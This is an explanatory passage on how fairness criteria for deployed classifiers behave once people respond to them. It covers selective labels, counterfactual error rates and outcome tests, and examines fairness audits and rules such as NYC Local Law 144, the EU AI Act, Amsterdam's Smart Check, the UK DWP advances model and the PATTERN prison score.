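*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. If the help works, it changes the outcomes used to judge the predictions. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a predictor can lose error-rate balance or predictive parity for this reason.

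Suppose each of two groups has 100 students who would drop out without help and 400 who would graduate anyway. The school flags 80 students of each kind in each group. Its help keeps 40 of the flagged students in group 1 from dropping out, but only 20 in group 2.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 20% / 20% | 27% / 24% |
| FNR | 20% / 20% | 33% / 25% |
| PPV | 50% / 50% | 25% / 38% |

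After deployment, the predictor looks worse on all three measures for group 1, which benefited more from the help. When a student graduates because of the help, a correct prediction becomes a false positive.

Mishler and Dalmasso propose defining fairness by counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a student would have dropped out without help. Under that definition, both error rates stay at 20% in both groups. But the school cannot observe this outcome for the students it helps, so it would have to estimate it.

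### When a fairer policy also performs better

Changes after deployment can also make the loss from a fairness constraint smaller than it first appears. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender that uses pre-deployment data to choose how much weight to give fairness. They ask whether, after people's scores have changed, a fairer policy could be at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and strictly better for one of them.

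A lender that cares about profit loses nothing on average today by lending to an applicant whose chance of repaying is exactly at the break-even point. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing further. The lender therefore gains in the long run by lending slightly below its break-even point.

In the main theorem, unfairness is the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Reducing this rate never requires the lender to refuse more people in the other group. Under the theorem's conditions, for every sufficiently small weight on fairness, including zero, some larger weight is a better choice.

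Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on US credit data in which 88% of applicants were white and 12% were Black. In their simulations, applicants lost 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. The lender's most profitable threshold for Black applicants before deployment was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | 37.5 | 75 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below which a fairer policy is better | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
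| Threshold for Black applicants at that weight | 620 | 580 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. When unfairness instead meant the gap between the groups' refusal rates, as in selection-rate parity, and the gain for repaying was 75 points, the lender narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants. Its losses on this larger group outweighed its gains, and it did best by giving fairness no weight.

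These simulations cover only one round of lending, and the assumption that a refusal lowers someone's score makes refusals look more harmful than they do in Liu and colleagues' model. Higher accuracy for the lender can also conceal harm. In a simulation where scores could only fall, giving more weight to fairness improved accuracy after deployment while Black applicants became less likely to repay. More of them had defaulted, so the lender was more often right to refuse them the next time. A lender that measured profit saw no such improvement.

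### How the criteria fare under each response

| Response | Error-rate balance | Predictive parity or calibration | Selection-rate parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether to offend | Minimises crime if evidence and scrutiny are equal and Δ is as large as possible | Generally conflicts with minimising crime if crime rates differ | Generally conflicts with minimising crime if crime rates differ |
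| Gaming | Ignores what innocent people pay to avoid a flag, and a stricter rule can widen the gap | Still conflicts with error-rate balance, because base rates do not change | A stricter rule can widen the gap |
| Cheating instead of complying | May not minimise crime if cheating is cheaper in one group | Says nothing about whether offenders cheated | Can nearly hold when crime rates are far apart |
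| Giving up on training | Can close the gap if Δ is large enough | Calibration can hold while expectations sustain the gap | Can close the gap or preserve it |
| Gradual change in scores or outcomes | Can help or harm borrowers, and can fail after deployment | Predictive parity can fail after deployment | Can help or harm borrowers |

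## Measuring error rates and behavioural response after deployment

An authority that uses a classifier knows whom it flagged, but often learns what people did in only some cases. A tax agency finds out who cheated among the people it audits, a bank finds out who repays among the people it lends to, and a court finds out who reoffends among the defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose true outcome, or label, the authority observes.

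An authority can check selection-rate parity without outcome labels. If it inspects the people it flags, it can calculate the PPV from the results, but the FPR and FNR also depend on people it did not inspect. If it refuses loans to the people it flags, or detains them, it sees outcomes only for the people it did not flag, so it cannot calculate the PPV either.

Leaving out the missing cases does not help. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that two groups can look equal among accepted applicants but differ in the whole population. Comparing the FPR among accepted applicants is uninformative, because none of them was refused a loan and the measured rate is therefore zero in every group.

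### Bounds and random inspections

Suppose that in the first invented example, which has 1,000 people in each group, inspectors check everyone who is flagged and no one else, and always learn whether the person is an offender. They find 400 offenders among the 500 people flagged in group A and 160 among the 320 flagged in group B. They don't know about the 100 offenders among the 500 unflagged people in A or the 40 among the 680 in B.

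A cautious evaluator would report the range of error rates consistent with the evidence. Counting everyone who was never caught as innocent gives an FPR of 17% in A and 19% in B, and an FNR of zero in both, when all four true rates are 20%.

| Evidence | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of flagged people | 17–100% / 19–100% | 0–56% / 0–81% |
| The same, assuming unflagged people offend no more often than flagged people | 17–50% / 19–32% | 0–50% / 0–68% |
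| Inspections of flagged people and a random 10% of the others | 18–23% / 19–22% | 12–29% / 9–38% |

The first two rows are bounds too wide to show whether the groups' error rates are equal. The last row requires 118 more inspections, 50 in A and 68 in B, which on average would find 10 offenders in A and 4 in B. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for a sample with exactly those results.

The random sample estimates the FPR well and the FNR badly. Most unflagged people are innocent, so a few more or fewer offenders among them hardly change the number of innocent people. But those few are a large share of the offenders the classifier missed. Estimating the FNR therefore requires a much larger sample, especially in a group with a low base rate.

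Random inspections also change the rule. If the inspection is itself the burden, an innocent person's chance of bearing it rises from 20% to 28% and an offender's from 80% to 82%, so Δ falls from 60 points to 54. If inspections impose no burden and only the offenders they uncover face a penalty, the extra inspections strengthen deterrence.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

An authority unwilling to inspect or lend at random can try to predict the outcomes it did not see. Suppose that 100 people in a group would repay a loan, and the bank approves 80 of them. It wrongly refuses the other 20, so the FPR is 20%. If the bank's model predicts that only 10 of the people it refused would have repaid, the measured FPR is 10 in 90, or 11%. The bank can thus lower its measured FPR by predicting that fewer of the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm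 trained to narrow a measured gap may exploit such errors without anyone intending it.

The distortion in a group's estimated base rate equals the share of people refused times the average prediction error among them. Suppose the model overstates the risk of default by 10 points in both groups, and the bank refuses 50% of one group and 70% of the other. The estimated base rates are then 5 and 7 points too high, which shifts the estimated difference between the groups by 2 points even though the model is equally wrong about both.

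Their remedy gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones. It draws on every policy the lender has used, since the lender may have accepted people under an earlier policy whom it would refuse under the current one. In partly simulated data, the resulting algorithm was about as fair and as profitable as one that had access to every outcome. But the weights become very unstable for types of people whom the lender has almost never accepted.

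Missing outcomes can also mislead an authority that keeps retraining its classifier. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far as possible from the one that full data would give, even if nobody responds to the rule. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a feature that the model can only treat as a bad sign or ignore. With full data, the model ignores it. If the lender starts by treating the feature as a bad sign, it accepts only the other 10%, who all repay, and retraining on those cases leads it to count the feature against applicants as heavily as the model allows.

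One proposed method trains the classifier against the worst case within bounds on each refused person's chance of repaying. If similar people have similar chances, the outcomes of people accepted in the past narrow these bounds. For example, if 70% of borrowers with a score of 600 repay, and the chance changes by at most 1 percentage point for every 5 points of score, then between 60% and 80% of people with a score of 550 would repay. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the average width of the bounds for refused applicants fell to about 8 percentage points, and this method came closer than the alternatives tested to the model trained on all outcomes.

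The method's weak point is the limit on how fast the chance can change, which a lender using a strict cut-off cannot learn from accepted applicants. When the researchers estimated this limit from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random, so even this method may need some random decisions.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

In the earlier school example, helping students changed the outcomes that evaluators would use to judge the predictor. Counterfactual error rates avoid this by using the outcome each student would have had without help, but the school has to estimate these rates.

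Counterfactual error rates are easy to estimate if the school uses a lottery to decide which flagged students get help. Each group had 100 students who would drop out without help and 400 who would graduate anyway, and the school flagged 80 of each kind. If the school helps a random three-quarters of the flagged students, about 20 of the 40 who miss out will drop out. Each of these 40 represents four flagged students, so the evaluator infers that about 80 flagged students would have dropped out without help and about 80 would not. Among the 340 unflagged students, 20 drop out. The counterfactual FNR is therefore 20 in 100 and the FPR is 80 in 400, both 20%. These rates don't depend on how well the help works.

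For cases without a lottery, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, estimate two things from past records: π, a person's chance of receiving the intervention, and *ŝ*, their risk without it. Each person's estimated outcome is then

*ŝ* + [(1 − T)/(1 − π)] × (Y − *ŝ*)

where T is 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for everyone else, and Y is the outcome that occurred. For people who received it, the formula relies on the prediction. For the others, it adds the prediction's error, with more weight on people who were unlikely to be left alone. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right in large samples if either π or *ŝ* is right.

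Researchers applied the doubly robust evaluation to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the intervention is an investigation and the outcome is another referral within six months. The model predicted the risk of another referral if there was no investigation. It seemed poorly calibrated by race under the standard evaluation, which uses the outcomes that occurred. The doubly robust evaluation showed that it was well calibrated. Black families' cases were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their risk, so the standard evaluation made the model appear to overestimate that risk.

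This approach requires the records to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can test. It also requires everyone to have had some chance of being left alone, and a strict cut-off gives no such chance to anyone above it. In the simulation of repeated retraining, a doubly robust method produced very large errors, and Valdrighi and colleagues suggest the cut-off may be the reason.

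### Outcome tests

Inspections reveal what flagged people did, so investigators of discrimination often compare hit rates, the share of inspections in each group that find an offence. When being flagged means being inspected, the hit rate is the PPV. Investigators who use this outcome test reason that if searches of one group succeed less often, officers must be searching its members on weaker suspicion.

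This reasoning runs into the infra-marginality problem, because a hit rate is an average. Suppose officers search 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 50 have a 90% risk and 50 have a 30% risk, while in the second, all 100 have a 60% risk. The hit rate is 60% in both groups, but the officers' threshold is at most 30% for the first group and could be 60% for the second.

In their 2001 work on vehicle searches, Knowles, Persico and Todd describe conditions under which the problem disappears. As in the inspection model described earlier, officers concentrate on the people most likely to offend, and the extra searches deter them. Within a group, every type of driver that officers search therefore ends up with the same hit rate, so the group's average hit rate equals the rate at the margin. The test works only if drivers know roughly how likely a search is and respond to it.

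Comparing officers is another way to find the marginal rate. Suppose two officers each see 1,000 drivers, with a similar mix. One searches 100 and finds contraband on 50, and the other searches 150 and finds it on 60. If the second officer would search everyone the first would, the additional 50 searches found 10 offenders. The marginal hit rate is therefore 20%, compared with average hit rates of 50% for the first officer and 40% for the second.

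### Whether error rates are easier to audit

Jung and colleagues claim that error-rate balance is easier to test than a common risk threshold. This is true only if a regulator can find out what unflagged people did more easily than it can identify marginal cases. The table shows what each test requires when flagging someone means inspecting them.

| Criterion | Conduct of flagged people | Conduct of unflagged people | Which cases were marginal |
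|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | No | No | No |
| Equal PPV | Yes | No | No |
| Common risk threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Error-rate balance | Yes | Yes | No |

For tax returns or benefit claims, information about unflagged people is probably easier to get than information about how officials chose their cases. A regulator can order random inspections without knowing how officials chose, whereas officials may never record their suspicions.

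Error rates are much harder to measure for criminal verdicts. Jung and colleagues assume that the regulator has "somehow obtained" the truth about guilt, but a court that acquits someone has usually already seen the best evidence available, so checking a random sample of acquittals would not reveal who was guilty. Their claim is therefore weakest in the setting they use to present the model.

### Designs that detect a response

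Accurate error rates for the current rule do not show whether people's behaviour depends on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the behaviour it produces, from an optimal model, which does best once people have responded to it. An evaluator can check stability using data from the deployed model alone, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would behave under every alternative. In the earlier example of a court with a 50% risk threshold, the rule made the fewest mistakes given the crime rate it produced, but another rule would have reduced crime.

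Recorded offences are a poor measure of the response because the rule also determines how many offences the authority detects. If that court replaced its 50% risk threshold with the crime-minimising signal threshold, the crime rate in group 1 would fall from 29.5% to 22.2%. But the court would catch more of the remaining offenders, so the number caught would rise from about 10 to 15 per 100 people. The evaluator needs a measure that does not depend on the rule, such as random inspections at the same rate before and after the change.

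With such a measure, several designs are possible:

- **Staged rollout.** The authority introduces the new rule in different areas on random dates, and the evaluator compares areas that have it with areas still waiting.
- **Randomised thresholds.** The authority sets slightly different thresholds for different areas. If it announces them, differences in offending show how people respond. If it keeps them secret and people do not find out, the additional flags reveal the marginal hit rate instead.
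- **Announced audits.** A tax agency tells a random set of taxpayers, before they file, that it will examine their returns. The difference between their returns and other people's shows how much the expected chance of an audit matters.

People talk to their neighbours, so randomising whole areas is safer than randomising individuals when news of the rule can spread.

The most important result is how much offending changes with Δ. In the court example, Δ in group 1 rises from 27 to 38 points and crime falls by 7.3 points, so each additional point of Δ prevents about 0.7 offences per 100 people. This estimates h(Δ), the density of people at the margin of offending. An authority that wants to weigh crimes against wrongful flags needs a separate estimate for each group. A rollout too small to provide these may still be large enough to detect an overall response, but not to identify the best thresholds.

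### Field evidence

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026), tested how people respond to an algorithm in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded how participants used their phones, as digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change their phone use. In others, the researchers randomly assigned them rewards for particular behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Each additional cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while each cent per person called during working hours led to only 0.5 more people called.

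Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers also varied how much they told people about the rule. Disclosing it reduced the performance of standard algorithms by 23% on average. For algorithms designed to rely less on easily changed behaviour, the estimated loss was about 8%. Manipulation was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

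These percentages may not carry over to a real credit score. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income or intelligence to begin with, so there was little accuracy to lose for those traits. The researchers had also discussed with participants how to change each kind of behaviour, so participants were unusually well prepared to game the decision rule.

Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from government programmes. When a census in Indonesia included a question about flat-screen televisions, people reported 16% fewer of them in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for a programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

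All three cases are mainly about gaming. Kaila found that larger speeding fines reduced reoffending by 15% over six months, which is closer to deterrence, but this result concerns the size of the penalty rather than the error rates. None of these studies measures how offending responds to Δ in two groups, which would best test how much Jung and colleagues' theorem matters in practice.

### Deterrence or gaming

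A fall in the number of flags could mean that fewer people offend or that offenders have learned to hide the evidence. Suppose the share of group A that the classifier flags falls from 50% to 41%. Either of these changes could explain it:

| | Before | Fewer people offend | Offenders hide evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
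| FNR | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| PPV | 80% | 68% | 76% |
| Offenders among unflagged people | 20% | 12% | 32% |

The PPV falls in both cases, and it falls further when the rule has reduced crime. An authority that judged its inspectors by their hit rate might therefore conclude that deterrence was a worse outcome than gaming. It can distinguish the two by inspecting unflagged people at random, because the share of offenders among them falls with deterrence and rises with gaming.

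To tell gaming from deterrence, an evaluator should compare the signals of known offenders before and after deployment, and then do the same for people known to be innocent. Checking whether the signal still predicts conduct as it used to is less reliable, because gaming and deterrence both change that relationship. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such a change concept shift and distinguish it from covariate shift, where people's features change but still imply the same outcomes. For example, if deterrence lowers the base rate in group A from 50% to 35%, the risk for someone with grade 3 evidence falls from 67% to 52%, even though the evidence is as strong as before.

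People may also fail to respond because they do not know the rule. Evaluators can ask them in a survey how likely they think it is that they would be flagged if they offended and if they did not. The difference between the two answers is the Δ they perceive, which may be far from the true Δ. An experiment that varies both the rule and whether people are told about it can separate ignorance from indifference. If the new rule changes behaviour only where the authority explains it, the problem is probably ignorance.

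People can also learn from enforcement. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study of a Chilean ban on selling an endangered fish, in which vendors learned from increased enforcement how inspections worked and how to evade them. A short trial could end before this learning happens, and its results could then overstate the lasting effect of a rule.

### Judging a predictor by what happens to people

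An evaluator can also ask directly whether using a predictor narrows the inequality that people care about. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) does this for long-term unemployment in Switzerland, using records from 2003. In that data, 43.6% of unemployed women and 39.7% of unemployed men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points.

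One study simulated an employment service that gives places on training and other programmes to the people at highest risk first, assigning each to the most effective programme with a free place. Here a flag is a high risk score, which usually brings help rather than harm. One version of the simulation used unconstrained risk scores, and another constrained the scores so that men and women had roughly equal false negative rates.

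| Risk scores | Places available | Women | Men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Same as in 2003 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal FNR | Same as in 2003 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained | Five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal FNR | Five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Women had higher unconstrained scores on average, so they received more of the places on effective programmes. The constraint made men's and women's scores more alike and moved some of those places to men. With the original number of places, the constraint left the gap slightly wider than it had been without any algorithm. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have preferred the constrained scores.

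These are forecasts, and they depend on assumptions similar to those behind counterfactual error rates. Zezulka and Genin also assume that the policy does not change the characteristics of people who become unemployed, and that each programme works equally well however many people take part. The second assumption is doubtful when the number of places rises fivefold, because some programmes may help participants partly by giving them an advantage over other job seekers. Zezulka and Genin recommend designing such policies so that evaluators can check the results afterwards, for example by assigning some places at random.

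## What fairness evaluations report today

Few published evaluations give false positive and false negative rates for each group, and the main legal rules do not require these rates. New York City's Local Law 144 is the most specific of these rules. Employers may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless they ensure it has had a bias audit and notify candidates, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law. Reworked's *NYC's New AI Bias Law Is in Effect. Here's What It Entails* adds that the audit is annual and must compare people by sex, race and ethnicity, and that employers must publish the results.

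### Rules on hiring, high-risk systems and disparate impact

The main metric in a New York audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Being selected is good here, so the selection rate is the share of people who are *not* flagged. If the classifier in the first invented example screened job applicants, it would select 50% of group A and 68% of group B, giving group A an impact ratio of 0.74. A perfect classifier would select 50% and 80%, for a worse ratio of 0.63. The audit therefore measures selection-rate parity without accounting for who was qualified.

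The impact ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when rejections are rare. If a tool rejects 2% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio is 0.98, although members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected.

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, notes that auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and may use test data if the tool has no record of real use. An employer does not have to act on a bad result, although publishing one could help applicants who sue. The law also does not require anyone to check whether applicants have changed their behaviour in response to the tool.

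The EU AI Act covers many more uses, including credit, benefits and policing, but sets no numerical test of fairness. Providers of high-risk systems can choose their own fairness criterion, but they must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and document the metrics they used for potentially discriminatory impacts. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. This feedback duty could apply to a lender that retrains its model on the loans it chose to make, but it doesn't require anyone to measure deterrence or gaming.

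These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the starting date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the regulation's main changes. This could help evaluators, who need to know which group each person belongs to before they can compare groups.

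Colorado's 2024 AI law would have imposed a broader duty, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). It also drops annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The remaining duties concern disclosure, record-keeping and consumers' rights, so the law implies no fairness criterion and does not require evidence about how people respond to the decision rule.

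SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. LawFuel reports that a stay on enforcement will last until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI will file that motion only after the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

US federal agencies have largely stopped comparing outcomes between groups. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it harms one group disproportionately and the organisation cannot justify it. Such cases usually start from selection rates. In April 2025, an executive order told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include this kind of liability, in words quoted by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Several agencies then acted on it:

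- In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey (2025).
- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the health department followed in July, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.
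- In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact in lending cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

The doctrine still applies outside these agencies. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that it remains a basis for employment claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and that state and local laws also use it.

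The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. One of its arguments, as HR Dive summarises it, is that fear of liability may push organisations into race-based decisions. Classifier theory gives this argument some support, because equal selection rates usually require a different threshold for each group when base rates differ. But an employer can also narrow the gap in selection rates without separate thresholds, by collecting better evidence or dropping a test that doesn't predict performance.

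### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam disclosed far more about its system than any of these rules would have required. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged suspicious ones for investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. The model used 15 features, none of which was an applicant's gender or ethnic background. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the code and documents, then designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

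This table describes the original model. Lighthouse published the share flagged, the false positive rate, the share wrongly flagged and the proportion of flags that were wrong. The other figures follow from those. An "offender" here is anyone whose application warranted investigation, including people who had made honest mistakes.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
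| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| FNR | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Δ, in points | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate had a higher FPR and a lower FNR, although its flags were slightly more likely to be correct. The base rates are doubtful. The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas its caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

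The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought predictive parity focused too narrowly on efficiency. The false positive share is (1 − p) × FPR, so equalising it does not equalise innocent people's risk of being flagged when base rates differ. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7% without changing the base rate, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The measure can also improve because more people offend, as with the reversed threshold described earlier.

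Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse for the other cases. In the retrained model, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in PPV between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants.

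Lighthouse concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The theorems do not prove this, and better evidence could narrow several gaps at once.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also failed on its other aims, because investigations increased while the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

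Lighthouse finds the decline in performance hard to explain, although it thinks the threshold was too low. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias. Applicants may also have changed how they filled in their forms, but the published analysis doesn't test for this. The city also replaced the old process completely during the pilot, so it had no group to compare these applicants with.

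### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff review the requests that the model flags as high risk and decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares the share of requests flagged and the PPV across groups. It counts a flag as correct if staff refused the advance.

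DWP publishes these only as ratios to a comparison group. The first four rows compare each age group with people aged 35 to 44.

| Group | Share flagged, as a ratio | PPV, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
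| People who reported an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people aged 66 or over, the ratios were 49.24 and 0.23, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, reasoning that the model should flag a group more often when it contains more fraud. This test matches none of the standard criteria, and poor results can pass it. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, but flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. If more than about 21% of the flags on single claimants were correct, couples were more likely than single claimants to be wrongly flagged, even though the model flagged them less often overall. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened because DWP does not publish the share of flags that were correct (the PPV).

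The figures for non-UK nationals show the same conflict between fairness criteria as the COMPAS dispute. The model flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Predictive parity roughly held, but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. If fraud is rare in both groups, the ratio of their FPRs must also be close to 2.27. DWP concluded that flags on non-UK nationals were less likely to be correct, although its analysis found no statistically significant difference.

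DWP appears to have the data needed to estimate error rates. It sends staff flagged requests mixed with a random sample of those the model rated as low risk, without telling them which are which. This addresses the selective labels problem, although the sample may be too small to give reliable rates for each group. The assessment reports no FPR or FNR for any group.

It does report that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. If the sample represents all requests, the share of fraudulent requests the model catches is 2.9 times the share of all requests it flags. (DWP says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but a sample that was half high-risk could not produce a figure above 2.) If the model flagged 5% of requests, it would catch about 15% of the fraudulent ones, and Δ would be about 10 points. The actual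 Δ is unknown because DWP withheld how often it uses the model from the transparency record it published in December 2025.

The department says the model has helped cut the estimated scale of this fraud by more than half. It does not separate fraud that the model caught from fraud that people no longer attempted. It also warns that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like a legitimate one from a particular group. This complicates every comparison in the table. If fraudsters start posing as single claimants, the base rate for recorded single claimants rises even though genuine single claimants behave as before.

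Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so the assessment does not cover race or sex. In October 2026, an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

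DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it, mainly to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026 after seeing classified information. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens are at no greater risk of disadvantage. The first claim does not establish the second, because other features can be related to nationality. DWP's ratio of 2.27 shows a large disparity for non-UK nationals as a whole but does not separate out EU citizens.

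The department is now extending this approach. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, with staff again making all the decisions.

### PATTERN, a prison score that can change

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Prisoners can lower their scores by completing programmes and avoiding misconduct, and a lower risk level can help them use credits towards earlier release. They therefore have a reason to respond to the score, which defendants assessed with COMPAS mostly lacked.

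The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review its risk assessment tool for prisoners every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* evaluates the tool for predictive accuracy, racial and ethnic neutrality, and "dynamic validity", or whether changes in a prisoner's score correspond to changes in their risk.

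The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports a 75% to 79% chance that a reoffender has a higher score than a non-reoffender. A tool can rank people well within every group and still overstate one group's risk.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the general recidivism scores from that tool, PATTERN, overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to White people. PATTERN therefore fails calibration across groups, and a common cut-off holds the overpredicted groups to a stricter standard, as it did for women assessed with COMPAS. The Justice Department has continued to use PATTERN while working to improve it.

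The reviewers also measured how much of the change in prisoners' scores came from age alone, because a prisoner's score falls as they get older, whatever they do. But removing the effect of age does not show whether prisoners joined a programme because it would lower their score or would have joined anyway. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare prisoners who had this incentive with similar prisoners who did not.

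### General-purpose models and AI hiring screens

Developers of general-purpose language models usually report fairness differently. In 2025, the system cards (safety reports published with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 included results on BBQ, a benchmark for stereotyped answers. A typical question describes an old man and a young man and asks which one struggled with a phone. If the description doesn't make this clear, the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

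A model that chooses the old man has relied on a stereotype, so the benchmark detects a real fault. But the benchmark involves no decision about an actual person and no base rate, so a good result is weak evidence about the false positive rate of a hiring or fraud tool built on the same model.

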